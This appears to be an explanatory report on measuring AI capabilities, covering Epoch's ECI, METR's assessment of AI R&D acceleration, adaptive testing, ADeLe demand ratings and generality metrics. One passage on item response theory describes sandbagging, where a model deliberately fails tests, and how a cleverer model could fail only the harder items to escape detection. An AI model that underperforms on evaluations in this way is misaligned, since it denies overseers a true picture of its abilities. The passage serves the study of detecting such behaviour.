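| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Expected score at ECI 166 | 84% | 99% |

The last row follows from the formula. ARC-AGI separated models near 145 well but can hardly distinguish today's leading models, while WeirdML still can.

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together with a Bayesian method, which starts from wide ranges of possible values and narrows them using the scores. This gives each model a range instead of a single number. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) lists better-justified uncertainty and the ability to compare models directly among the reasons for adopting this method.

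Models tested on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks together. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out, this makes it possible to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. For example, a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no benchmark in common, but models released in between were tested on both the old benchmarks and the new ones.

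The comparison is only as reliable as those links. Suppose only one model was tested on both of two groups of benchmarks, and its developer tuned it for the newer group. Its inflated scores would make the newer benchmarks look too easy, so the comparison would underestimate the ability of every model tested only on those.

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch fits the data on a raw scale, then converts it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If their raw scores were 1 and 3, one raw unit would equal 10 points, and a model with a raw score of 4.5 would get 165. Because the two reference models' scores are fixed, they have no uncertainty, and every other model's range describes its position relative to them.

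Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the general ECI, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch also calculates scores from the benchmarks in one field. Astra led in mathematics with a record 170, but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A model that leads on the general index can therefore trail in a particular field. Epoch has a separate index for cybersecurity, which includes tests that the general ECI leaves out.

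Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places on the index. Neither met Epoch's employee standard in Hong's tests, so a model can lead the index and still fall short at one organization's ordinary work.

### Anthropic's index and METR's assessment

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, uses Epoch's method with additional results from internal benchmarks. Anthropic introduced the AECI in its documentation for Claude Mythos Preview as a plot, so readers had to extract the values themselves.

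According to a third-party page titled *Epoch AI*, the AECI's data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. The public and internal data are sparsely linked, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with ECI scores.

The AECI is the main public measure in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives 1.9-fold as the central estimate and adds that METR considers the cause uncertain. METR's broader estimate is that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

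Mowshowitz notes that including recent internal models raised this estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the redacted evidence included METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI. The AECI can show that scores rose faster, but it cannot identify the cause.

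A claim that progress is 1.9 times as fast also assumes that each point represents the same amount of progress. Epoch AI says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The logistic formula makes these rises equal in one sense, because on any given benchmark each extra point multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. A differently shaped curve could fit the scores about as well while stretching one end of the scale. A mild stretch wouldn't turn a 1.9-fold acceleration into steady progress, but it could easily account for the difference between 1.7 and 1.9. Ho and colleagues add that their method for detecting accelerations looks for a single break in the trend, whereas a real acceleration may be more gradual.

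METR's November 20, 2026 update also uses a measure abbreviated MCI. Kinniment and colleagues describe how they model it in a separate appendix from those on human baselines and checks of the time horizon.

### What evaluators gain

Human baselines are slow and expensive to collect, whereas evaluators usually already have the AI results. Old benchmarks also remain useful after the best models have solved them, because they help place older models on the same scale.

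Evaluators can then test a human order of difficulty by estimating how hard each task is for AI without using the human times, and comparing those estimates with the times. *BRIDGE* did this across several benchmarks and found that difficulty for models rose linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible test is better, because a straight line can fit well on average and still miss a flat stretch like the one they found by letting the line bend.

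The same statistical model can make tests much shorter. The information that one attempt at an item gives about an AI model's ability is a²P(1 − P), where P is the AI model's chance of success. For model B, this is 9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.25 for the train ticket and about 0.045 for the recipe, so one attempt at the ticket is about as informative as 50 at the recipe. An adaptive test estimates the AI model's ability after each answer and picks the most informative item next.

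*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied item response theory to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. For several of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items were enough to recover a model's score on the full benchmark, which cut the cost of evaluation by 97% to 99%. These benchmarks measure how safely a model behaves, such as how strictly it refuses requests, but the same statistical method applies to capability benchmarks.

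They also used the method to detect naive sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. If a strong model fails items at random, it will fail some that it should almost never fail. A cleverer model could fail only the items above a certain difficulty. Its results would then look exactly like a weaker model's, so no check on the pattern of answers could expose it.

### The scale moves with the pool of models

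Adding models or benchmarks can change the scores of models that nobody has retested. In the earlier example, the raw scores were 1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3 for GPT-5 and 4.5 for a newer model. If new data raise GPT-5's raw score to 3.2 and leave the other two unchanged, GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition, and the newer model falls from 165 to about 162. Epoch AI expects such shifts to be slight, but the drop in this example is larger than Astra's lead over Fable 5.1.

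A new kind of model can also change the order of the items. Suppose a model E succeeds on 95% of its attempts at the train ticket but 5% at the recipe. Its ticket result implies an ability of 2 and its recipe result an ability of −5. No single ability fits both results, so the software would probably give the recipe a lower discrimination, which changes how much the recipe counts for every other model. If most models in the pool were like E, the recipe would become one of the hardest tasks on the scale.

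Evaluators can prevent this by estimating the items' difficulties once, on a fixed pool, and keeping those values when they test later models. The scores then stay stable, but the difficulties may go out of date. If an item's answer leaks into training data, new models will answer it easily while its recorded difficulty stays high, so the scale will overestimate their abilities. Evaluators can also repeat the fit, leaving out one developer's models at a time. This shows how much the order depends on any one developer, but not how it would change for a kind of system that nobody has built.

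### Shared blind spots

Models trained in similar ways often fail the same items, and a difficulty scale fitted to their results doesn't separate hard items from items that happen to expose the models' shared weakness. A scale built from models like GPT-3.5 would rate additions with longer answers as very hard, although putting commas in the numbers makes them much easier.

The three hundred models also provide much less evidence than three hundred independent ones would, since many are successive versions from the same few companies. Epoch's method estimates a separate amount of noise for each benchmark but has no term for strengths and weaknesses that a developer's models share, so its uncertainty ranges are probably too narrow. Epoch AI also cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimize for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index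 understates how far those models are behind.

Faulty questions cause a similar error. If the official answer is wrong, nearly every model fails and the question looks extremely hard. When stronger models fail it more often than weaker ones, its discrimination is negative, which is a warning sign. The ECI can't detect this because it works with whole benchmarks and allows only positive slopes. *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026 by the nonprofit AI laboratory Ai2, audits benchmarks question by question to find out which capabilities they measure.

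The software returns an ability score even when no single ability explains the results. Burden warns against treating such an abstract quantity as real without evidence that it is valid. In AI evaluation, he gives most weight to whether it predicts scores on other tests. An index should therefore have to predict results that were not used to fit it.

One solution is to estimate several abilities for each model. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* includes people and AI systems in the same fit, and uses four abilities because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. With separate abilities for language and for using computers, model E's results would no longer be contradictory. But estimating more abilities requires more varied data, and somebody must decide how to weight them before ranking the models. Including people helps to reveal weaknesses common to all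 the models, although it requires collecting human results again.

### Items that no model has solved

The most serious failure concerns tasks beyond every current system. Suppose A, B and C each try a new item once and all fail. If its discrimination is 1, the probability of three failures depends on its difficulty as follows:

| Difficulty of the new item | Probability that A, B and C all fail |
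|---|---|
| 3 | 61% |
| 5 | 93% |
| 10 | 99.95% |

When every AI system tested fails a task, the results put a rough lower limit on its difficulty but no upper limit. The failures become more probable the harder the task is assumed to be, so the difficulty that best explains them is infinite. An evaluator who wants to know when AI will be able to carry out a dangerous attack can't tell from these failures alone whether the attack is just out of reach or far beyond current systems.

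The ECI avoids infinite values by changing scores of 0 to 0.001 before the fit. But a model's expected score falls to 0.001 when its ECI is about 33 points below the benchmark's difficulty if the benchmark has ARC-AGI's slope, and about 86 points below if it has WeirdML's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.6 Sol are roughly 33 points apart. If every model scores zero on a benchmark, the results can't show which slope is right.

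Bayesian methods can always give a finite estimate because they start from a limited range of possible difficulties. Epoch AI, for instance, allows raw difficulties from −50 to 50. But for an item that no system has solved, the estimate depends heavily on the upper limit and on the slope the researchers expect. It is better to report such a difficulty as "at least" some value than as a single number.

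Evaluators can also run many more attempts. If model C succeeds once in a thousand tries, the log-odds are about −6.9, which gives a difficulty of 8.9 with a discrimination of 1, or 5.5 with a discrimination of 2. That narrows the range of possible difficulties a good deal, but a thousand attempts at a long task are expensive, and on many tasks the model will still fail every time.

Scoring a task's intermediate steps gives information before any system can complete the whole task. In a simulated attack on a computer network, for example, an evaluator might learn that systems can find a flaw and gain entry but can't move between computers. The evaluator can then measure the difficulty of each solved step. The whole attack may still be harder than any of its steps, because the system has to choose the steps, connect them and recover from mistakes.

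Even a good estimate of a task's difficulty wouldn't be enough to predict when AI systems will be able to do it. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable item response models to METR's results. The models give similar estimates for the past but very different forecasts.

The remaining option is to predict an unsolved item's difficulty from its properties. Evaluators can find which properties explain the difficulty of solved items, such as the number of steps or the specialist knowledge they need, and apply the same relation to the unsolved item. This works only if the solved items also vary in whatever makes the unsolved item hard. For example, if no solved item requires a system to hide its activity from defenders, evaluators can't estimate from the results how much difficulty that adds.

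## Rating what a task demands

To predict an unsolved item's difficulty from its properties, an evaluator must first decide which properties to rate. ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method Zhou and colleagues published in Nature in 2026, uses 18 abilities. A language model rates how much of each ability an item requires, from 0 for none to "5+" for a very high level. These ratings don't depend on how any AI system performs, so they stay the same when new systems come out, but people still set the unit of the scale.

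### From rubrics to predictions

Eleven of the abilities are cognitive, such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, measure how unusual an item is and how long it takes. Ten easy additions scored as one item are harder to get entirely right than a single addition, but they require no more arithmetic skill, so only their volume is higher. A separate rating, from 0 to 100%, gives the chance that a guess will be wrong.

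Each ability has a rubric that describes the levels, with three example items for each level. For knowledge of the formal sciences, such as mathematics and computer science, the levels roughly follow the stages of education:

| Level | Knowledge required |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Elementary school |
| 2 | Middle school |
| 3 | High school |
| 4 | Undergraduate degree |
| 5+ | Graduate study or beyond |

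In one item, Miranda enlarges a picture 4 cm wide and 6 cm long to a width of 10 cm without changing its proportions. The question is how long the new picture is. The answer is 15 cm, because both sides grow by a factor of 2.5. Proportions are middle-school mathematics, so the item's level is 2. The human raters and GPT-4o, which rated the full set, both gave it that level, and none of the item's other ratings was higher.

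The next step is to plot a characteristic curve for each ability. An item counts towards an ability's curve only if no other ability has a higher rating on that item. Miranda's picture therefore counts at level 2 for formal sciences. Another item, about a 58-year-old man, is rated 2 for identifying relevant information but 5 for applied science. A model that failed this item would probably have lacked the applied science knowledge, so the item doesn't count towards the curve for identifying relevant information. Because of this filter, the curve for Llama-3.1-405B described earlier used only about 3,800 of the 16,108 items.

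Zhou and colleagues make every curve fall eventually by assuming that success is zero at level 20, and they give this invented point half of the total weight in the fit. They define ability as the level at which a curve crosses 50%, and some of the fitted abilities were above 5. Since the ratings stop at 5+, those values are extrapolations that depend partly on the invented point.

A model's profile lists its level on each of the 18 abilities, and an evaluator can compare it with an item's ratings. For example, if there were only four abilities, a model with a profile of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail an item that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is two levels too low. For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues use a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees. They train a separate forest for each AI system, using the items' ratings and whether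 the system solved each item.

### Agreement between raters

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 items on each rubric, with three people rating each item. They then met to settle the larger disagreements. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the ratings are as scattered as random choices. The raters' agreement with one another averaged 0.83 before the meeting, and GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86.

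Researchers usually treat anything above 0.7 as good agreement. But on a six-level scale, two ratings that are one level apart score about 0.83, so raters could often differ by one level and still produce these averages. Some disagreements were larger. For a question about the results of fertilization, the human raters gave a 0 for applied science and GPT-4o gave a 4, perhaps because the humans considered it pure biology.

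The method doesn't depend on GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3, whose ratings agreed with people's almost as well and gave predictions of nearly the same accuracy. A much smaller Llama model did somewhat worse on both counts.

GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the models tested, and its results were the easiest to predict. In this check, they were still the easiest to predict when either of the other models did the rating, so GPT-4o's ratings are unlikely to have reflected its own weaknesses instead of the demands of the items.

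### Predicting success on new items

Zhou and colleagues took the items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and gave them to 15 language models. These were six OpenAI models (from Babbage-002 to o1), five Llama 3 models, and four small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The newest came out around the start of 2025, so the profiles are a poor guide to current systems, and the experiment is mainly useful as a test of the method.

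A prediction method's score is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen item that a model solved a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen item that the model failed. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones.

| Information used | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
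|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demand ratings and the guessing rating | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful of those 19 ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Question text, with a language model trained to predict success | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Question text, as an average of word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Atypicality, volume and guessing only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One overall rating of difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

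On familiar tasks, the ratings predict only as well as the trained language model, though training a random forest on them takes seconds instead of hundreds of hours. The ratings do better on unfamiliar material, where the other methods lose more accuracy. Their probabilities are also closer to actual success rates. Zhou and colleagues report an average calibration error on new benchmarks of about 4 percentage points for the ratings and 12 for the trained language model.

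For the last row, GPT-4o rated how difficult each question seemed, from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, predictions from this rating alone scored 0.70, so the other ratings added only 0.05. Six ratings also did nearly as well as all 19. The results are good evidence that rating demands helps with prediction, but they do little to show that there are 18 separate abilities.

The ratings' advantage over the trained language model almost disappeared for o1, the strongest model, which reasons at length before answering. On new benchmarks, the ratings scored 0.83 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.74 for the trained language model. For o1, the scores were 0.71 and 0.70. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions for such models partly to a shortage of very hard items, since the best models succeeded on a good share of items even at level 5. That explanation is plausible, and adding harder items would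 test it. So far, the ratings have been least useful for the kind of model that most resembles today's.

#### Explaining results that seem to conflict

The ratings also help explain why a model can appear to reason well on one benchmark and badly on another. One of the small DeepSeek models got nearly full marks on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. On OlymMATH, which has olympiad-style problems, it scored 62% on the easy half and 13% on the hard half. Zhou and colleagues found that GSM8K requires little reasoning, while the easy OlymMATH problems cluster around level 3 and more of the hard ones are at level 4. The model's ability was in that range, where its success rate is most sensitive to demand, so a modest rise in demand caused a large drop in its score.

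The difficulty of some other benchmarks has little to do with reasoning. GPQA is a set of expert science questions that AI developers often cite as a reasoning test, but its highest demands are for knowledge. A widely discussed 2025 paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models increasingly large versions of puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi and took the models' eventual failure as a sign that they can't reason. According to the ratings, enlarging the puzzles mostly increases the volume of work. These explanations are reasonable, but Zhou and colleagues proposed them after seeing the results, so they are weaker evidence than successful predictions.

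### A common unit for different abilities

An evaluator can say that a model is better at reasoning than at mathematics only if the levels mean the same thing for both. The filter for the characteristic curves also needs comparable levels, because it compares ratings for different abilities. If a 3 for volume were as demanding as a 5 for knowledge, the filter would keep the wrong items.

Zhou and colleagues calibrated the levels by how rare success is among people, because they needed a quantity that makes sense for every ability. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(level − 1) should succeed, which is one in ten at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3, and one in a thousand at level 4. They also considered calibrating some abilities with items they could generate, for example by adding reasoning steps. That would give reasoning a clear unit, but a reasoning step isn't comparable with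 a stage of schooling.

Zhou and colleagues first developed the rule for the knowledge rubrics, where they looked at statistics on how many people reach each stage of education, and then extended it to the other abilities. They did not measure how many people could solve the items, and the rule sometimes looks badly off. For example, it implies that only one person in ten could work out the length of Miranda's picture, which seems too low for a middle-school problem.

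In the paper's more formal version of the rule, a random group of 10^level people should have at least a 95% chance of including somebody who succeeds. For level 2 the group has 100 people, so a success rate of 3% is enough, since 1 − 0.97^100 is about 95%. The two versions differ by a factor of about three.

The common unit has other drawbacks. Level 11 corresponds to a success rate of one person in ten billion, and fewer than ten billion people are alive. The unit can't distinguish between tasks that are beyond everyone, though evaluators will increasingly need to compare AI systems on such tasks. Volume, one of the 18 demands, is also tied to human performance in a second way, because its level depends on the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to complete the task.

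Neither the rule nor the logistic curve supports Zhou and colleagues' description of the levels as a ratio scale, on which level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. Under the rule, success at level 6 is a thousand times rarer than at level 3. The curve gives meaning to differences between levels, but not to ratios.

The good predictions don't show that the common unit is right, because a random forest only uses cut-offs in each rating, such as "knowledge above 3". If someone doubled every knowledge rating, the cut-offs would double too and the predictions would stay the same. A fairer test of the unit would use a formula that treats a one-level gap the same way for every ability.

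Zhou and colleagues tried such a formula, which subtracts each demand from the matching ability, converts the gap to a probability with the logistic function, and averages the results. Its best version scored 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the random forest on familiar tasks. Unequal units and the formula's simplicity could each explain some of the shortfall, so the comparison doesn't show whether the unit is sound.

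### Calibrating to the world's population

Romero and colleagues try to replace the rule of thumb with estimates. They use people's test results to estimate how many people worldwide would have succeeded. They can then check how much rarer success becomes from one level to the next for each kind of ability.

Romero and colleagues used text-only questions from five sources:

- PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds
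- TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for younger pupils
- ICAR, a free collection of reasoning tests
- a two-minute reasoning test from UK Biobank, a large health study of people aged 40 to 69
- ReliabilityBench, a set of 401 questions with answers from 189 people in the United States and Britain

None of these groups represents humanity. To correct for this, Romero and colleagues gave language models each question, a description of the group that answered it and the group's success rate, and asked them to estimate the success rate in the world's population. For example, 19% of the PISA pupils could calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. A model then had to estimate the share of all people who could do so in 2025, allowing for factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and illness.

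Nobody has tested a random sample of the world's population, so the researchers checked the method on a smaller problem. They gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked them to estimate the success rate of everyone who took the test. The table compares these estimates with a baseline that uses the subgroup's own rate as the estimate.

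| | ICAR | TIMSS |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the subgroup's own rate | 6.8 points | 12.9 points |
| Average error of the models' estimates | 3.0–4.3 points | 12.1–16.4 points |
| Correlation of the subgroup's own rate with the true rate | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Correlation of the models' estimates with the true rate | 0.92–0.98 | 0.53–0.71 |

On ICAR the estimates roughly halved the error. On TIMSS the language models mostly did no better than the unadjusted rates and were worse at ranking the questions by difficulty. Results also varied by country. The method worked in a group of mainly Western countries, where a minority of the world's people live. The correlation averaged 0.59 for that group, which included the United States, England and Australia, and 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, South Korea, Egypt and Indonesia.

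The low errors on ICAR are weak support for the worldwide estimates, which are also harder to make. In the ICAR check, the subgroup was part of the larger group, and everyone had taken the test. The world's population includes babies, people with dementia and people who never went to school.

#### What the calibration found

If the rule of thumb were right, success would become ten times rarer with each level, whatever the ability. Romero and colleagues estimated this factor, which they call the base, for groups of abilities. The last column is the square of the base.

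| Ability | Base | How much rarer success becomes over two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 10 | 100 times |
| Volume | 32 | 1,000 times |
| Attention | 17 | 300 times |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 45 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 26 times |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | 3 times |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 2.6 times |

If these estimates are even roughly right, the step from level 2 to level 4 is enormous for volume but small for comprehension. Romero and colleagues conclude that, once the scales are comparable, AI systems are further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities. The choice of unit can therefore change which of a model's abilities looks strongest.

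The individual values are uncertain because each comes from a straight line through at most five averages, and some of the lines fit poorly. For social cognition the line sloped the wrong way, with success becoming more common as the level rose, probably because there were too few items. The low bases may also reflect how people design tests. A school assessment seldom includes a question that only one child in a thousand can answer, so the data contain few items hard enough to show a steep fall. But the range from 1.6 to 32 is so wide that a single base of 10 for every ability is probably wrong.

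### People or AI models as the reference

Romero and colleagues prefer people as the reference because the population of AI models changes too quickly. For example, Zhou and colleagues cite two studies that looked for the underlying abilities that best explain the scores of a set of language models. The studies came out within about a year of each other, but the first found three abilities and the second found only one. Zhou and colleagues think this is most likely because the studies used different models. If the number of abilities on a scale depends on the choice of models, the scale isn't a good basis for comparisons over several years.

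Romero and colleagues argue that using people to set a scale and then measuring people on it is no more circular than doing the same with length. Someone could define a unit as the average length of a human foot, then use it to measure both individual feet and tables. Their argument is sound, since a unit can come from any object, provided its size is fixed. But feet are easy to measure, and nobody has measured the world's success rate on any of these items.

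So evaluators have plenty of AI results, but these keep changing. The human reference is stable but poorly known. An evaluator could keep the scale stable by permanently using one set of estimates for the human reference, even if they later turn out to be inaccurate. But a claim such as "one person in a thousand can do this" would still be only as accurate as those estimates.

### Could the scale do without people?

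One way to remove the human unit is to give each ability its own levels, such as the number of reasoning steps or the length of the text to search, and give up comparisons between abilities. Predictions would be almost as accurate, because a random forest doesn't need a common unit. Evaluators could still say that one model reasons better than another, but they couldn't say whether a model is better at reasoning than at comprehension. The filter for the characteristic curves would also stop working, so they would need items that isolate one ability. Zhou and colleagues found that such items are rare in existing benchmarks.

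An evaluator can also take the unit from AI results. Suppose one extra level of reasoning cuts a model's odds of success to a quarter, and one extra level of knowledge cuts them in half. Two levels of knowledge then have the same effect as one level of reasoning, so the evaluator can rescale the levels to match. This requires no human data, but a unit fitted to one model family would probably not suit another. When Zhou and colleagues ranked the ratings by how much they helped to predict success, logical reasoning came second for the Llama models, fifth for OpenAI's, and outside the top ten for the DeepSeek models.

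A common unit could also come from outcomes. Suppose a clinic uses AI to sort letters from patients and finds that one more level of comprehension prevents 20 mistakes per thousand letters, while one more level of medical knowledge prevents 5. For this clinic, a level of comprehension is worth four levels of knowledge. The unit here is mistakes prevented, which doesn't depend on how many people could sort the letters, but the ratio would be different for a law firm.

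Evaluators therefore don't need a human unit to predict results or track a single ability. To compare abilities in general, they need some reference population or set of purposes, and people are a reasonable choice if the evaluators state the uncertainty.

### Human assumptions in the abilities and the raters

Even with a different unit, the list of abilities would reflect human ideas. It draws on psychologists' classifications of human abilities, as well as on animal research and AI. Zhou and colleagues left out some human categories, such as processing speed, that they thought would reveal little about machines, but the list could easily be missing an ability that matters only to machines.

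The raters don't correct this. GPT-4o was trained on text that people wrote and applied rubrics that people wrote, and its ratings were checked against people's. High agreement shows that it applied the rubrics much as the people who wrote them did, but agreement will be just as high if GPT-4o and the people all overlook the same demand.

Zhou and colleagues accept much of this. They call all taxonomies "culture-laden", partly because people have to be able to understand them. They decided against basing the list on machine behavior alone because the population of machines is more arbitrary and changes faster than the human population. They don't treat human ratings as the truth, and they see successful prediction as separate support for the rubrics. They expect other researchers to add abilities.

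This is a good defense of using the ratings, since a list of human origin can still predict what machines do. But predicting well on average doesn't show that the list is complete. Commas made long additions much easier for GPT-3.5 without changing the sums, so a rater would probably give the versions with and without commas the same levels. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that two similar phrasings of a question can get the same ratings even when a model answers them differently.

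Evaluators can look for such gaps by collecting items where the predictions were confident but wrong. If these items share a feature, such as long numbers without commas, evaluators can change only that feature, test the model again, and add a new rubric if the results change.

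## Turning a capability profile into a measure of generality

A profile such as ADeLe's shows how far each of a model's abilities reaches, but neither the profile nor an average score shows how general the model is, meaning how evenly it succeeds across different kinds of tasks up to its level of difficulty. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) describes two systems that each answer 15 of 24 questions correctly (62.5%). One gets nearly all the easier questions right, and its accuracy drops sharply as they get harder. The other makes mistakes at every level of difficulty because it fails every question from one of the four subject areas.

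To tell a specialist from a modest generalist, an evaluator has to know how difficult the tasks are. Checking only how much each system's scores vary from task to task would give the wrong answer here. The 24 questions form six tasks, and the system with the blind spot gets something right in every one, so its scores look even. The other system scores zero on two tasks, but those tasks are hard, and any system of limited ability would fail them.

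### Capability and spread

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore start from the characteristic curve. If ψ(h) is a system's success rate on tasks of difficulty h, its capability is the area under the curve:

capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

A system that solves everything up to difficulty 3 and nothing beyond has a capability of 3. A system that solves half of everything up to difficulty 6 has the same capability, so a second number has to describe the shape of the curve:

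spread = √(2M − capability²), where M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

M counts each success in proportion to its difficulty. For a given capability, M is lowest when all the successes are at the easy end, and the spread is then zero. Moving successes from easy tasks to harder ones raises M and therefore the spread. Generality is the inverse:

generality = 1 / spread

A system with no spread has infinite generality. Its behavior is easy to predict because if it can solve a task, it can also solve every easier one. The formulas can be applied without comparing the system to others, as long as the difficulties come from the tasks themselves.

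### The same results in two orders

Suppose two AI systems, P and Q, attempt six tasks many times each.

| Task, from easiest to hardest for people | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one line through a tangle of lines | 100% | 30% |
| Find a route on a hand-drawn map | 90% | 0% |
| Put 200 surnames in alphabetical order | 80% | 80% |
| Write a short program | 30% | 100% |
| Draw a floor plan to scale | 0% | 0% |
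| Solve a difficult integral | 0% | 90% |

If each task covers one unit of difficulty, capability is the sum of the success rates, which is 3.0 for both systems. To get 2M, we multiply the six success rates by 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 and add the results. For P this gives 1 + 2.7 + 4 + 2.1 = 9.8, so its spread is √(9.8 − 3.0²), or 0.89. For Q the sum is 21.2 and the spread is 3.49. A system that succeeded half the time at every task would have a spread of 3.0, so Q is less general than a system whose success doesn't depend on difficulty.

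Now suppose we rank the tasks by how many of a hundred other AI systems succeed at them. The order from easiest to hardest is the program, the integral, the surnames, the tangle, the map and the floor plan.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Capability in either order | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Spread in human order | 0.89 | 3.49 |
| Spread in machine order | 3.22 | 0.89 |
| Generality in human order | 1.12 | 0.29 |
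| Generality in machine order | 0.31 | 1.12 |

Q is now the general system and P the erratic one, although no success rate has changed. Real systems would rarely swap places this exactly. Capability stayed the same only because the tasks are evenly spaced in both orders. With measured difficulties, the gaps between tasks could also change, which would change capability.

### How much of "jagged" ability is real?

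AI researchers often call models jagged because they do some very hard things well and some easy things badly. *The Shape of AI*, an essay by one of the people who coined "Jagged Frontier" in 2023, explains that the phrase refers to strengths and weaknesses that don't match human intuitions about difficulty. By that definition, Q is jagged and P is not.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, are open about this dependence and call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". Their jaggedness index expresses a model's score on each task as the number of standard deviations above or below the human average, cuts off values beyond 3, and takes the standard deviation of the results. They illustrate it with two benchmarks, the AIME mathematics competition and the original ARC puzzles:

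| | Mathematics | Puzzles | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

A model that scores zero on this index can still be better at some things than others, as long as people are too. The index also depends on which people supply the averages. In this example, the mathematics average comes from experts and the puzzle average doesn't, so a different choice of mathematicians would change how jagged Gemini looks.

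The averages could instead come from other AI systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15 in mathematics and 41% on the puzzles. If comparable models averaged 12 in mathematics, with a standard deviation of 1.2, and 35% on the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 12 points, its values would be 1.0 and 0.5, and the index would fall from 1.50 to 0.25.

A system's spread is lowest when we rank the tasks by its own success rates. For P and Q that minimum is 0.89, and it comes from tasks they sometimes solve and sometimes fail. A system that succeeded half the time at all six tasks would have a spread of 3.0 in every order, because reordering the tasks can't make it more reliable. If a system always solves some tasks and always fails the others, it is perfectly general in at least one order.

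Reordering the tasks also doesn't remove disagreement between systems. P is much better than Q at following the tangle but much worse at the integral, so they can't both be steady on the same scale. One compromise order gives them spreads of 2.1 and 2.0, and in every possible order at least one of them has a spread above 2.

Q can't find a route on a hand-drawn map, however we rank that task. Whether this failure is surprising does depend on the ranking. People expect a system that can solve integrals to be able to read a map, so Q's failure surprises them.

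An evaluator could make almost any system look general by ranking the tasks' difficulty to fit its results, but the ranking would then predict nothing. The ranking has to be based on something else, such as the tasks' structure or the results of other systems. A low spread then shows that the ranking predicts this system's successes well. A high spread may mean that the system is specialized or that the ranking is wrong for it, and an evaluator can't distinguish the two from the spread alone.

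### Results for people, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to many existing sets of results. To compare tests with different scales, they rescaled generality to run from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the subject solves every task up to some difficulty and none above it, 0 means that success doesn't depend on difficulty, and −1 means that the subject solves only the hardest tasks.

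| Test | Subjects | Basis of difficulty | Average generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting dots in mazes | 496 people | Properties of the maze | 0.31 |
| Continuing letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Kt | 0.41 |
| Recognizing distorted pictures | People, macaques, neural networks | Amount of distortion | 0.54 |
| Telling new odors from old ones | 10 rats | Number of odors to remember | 0.28 |
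| Atari video games | 23 AI systems and a human reference | Ranking of results | 0.83 |
| Physical problems | 53 orangutans | Ranking of results | 0.74 |

The table doesn't show that orangutans are more general than people. The difficulties in the last two tests come from the subjects' own results, which tends to produce smoother curves, as the machine order did for Q. Comparisons within a single test are safer.

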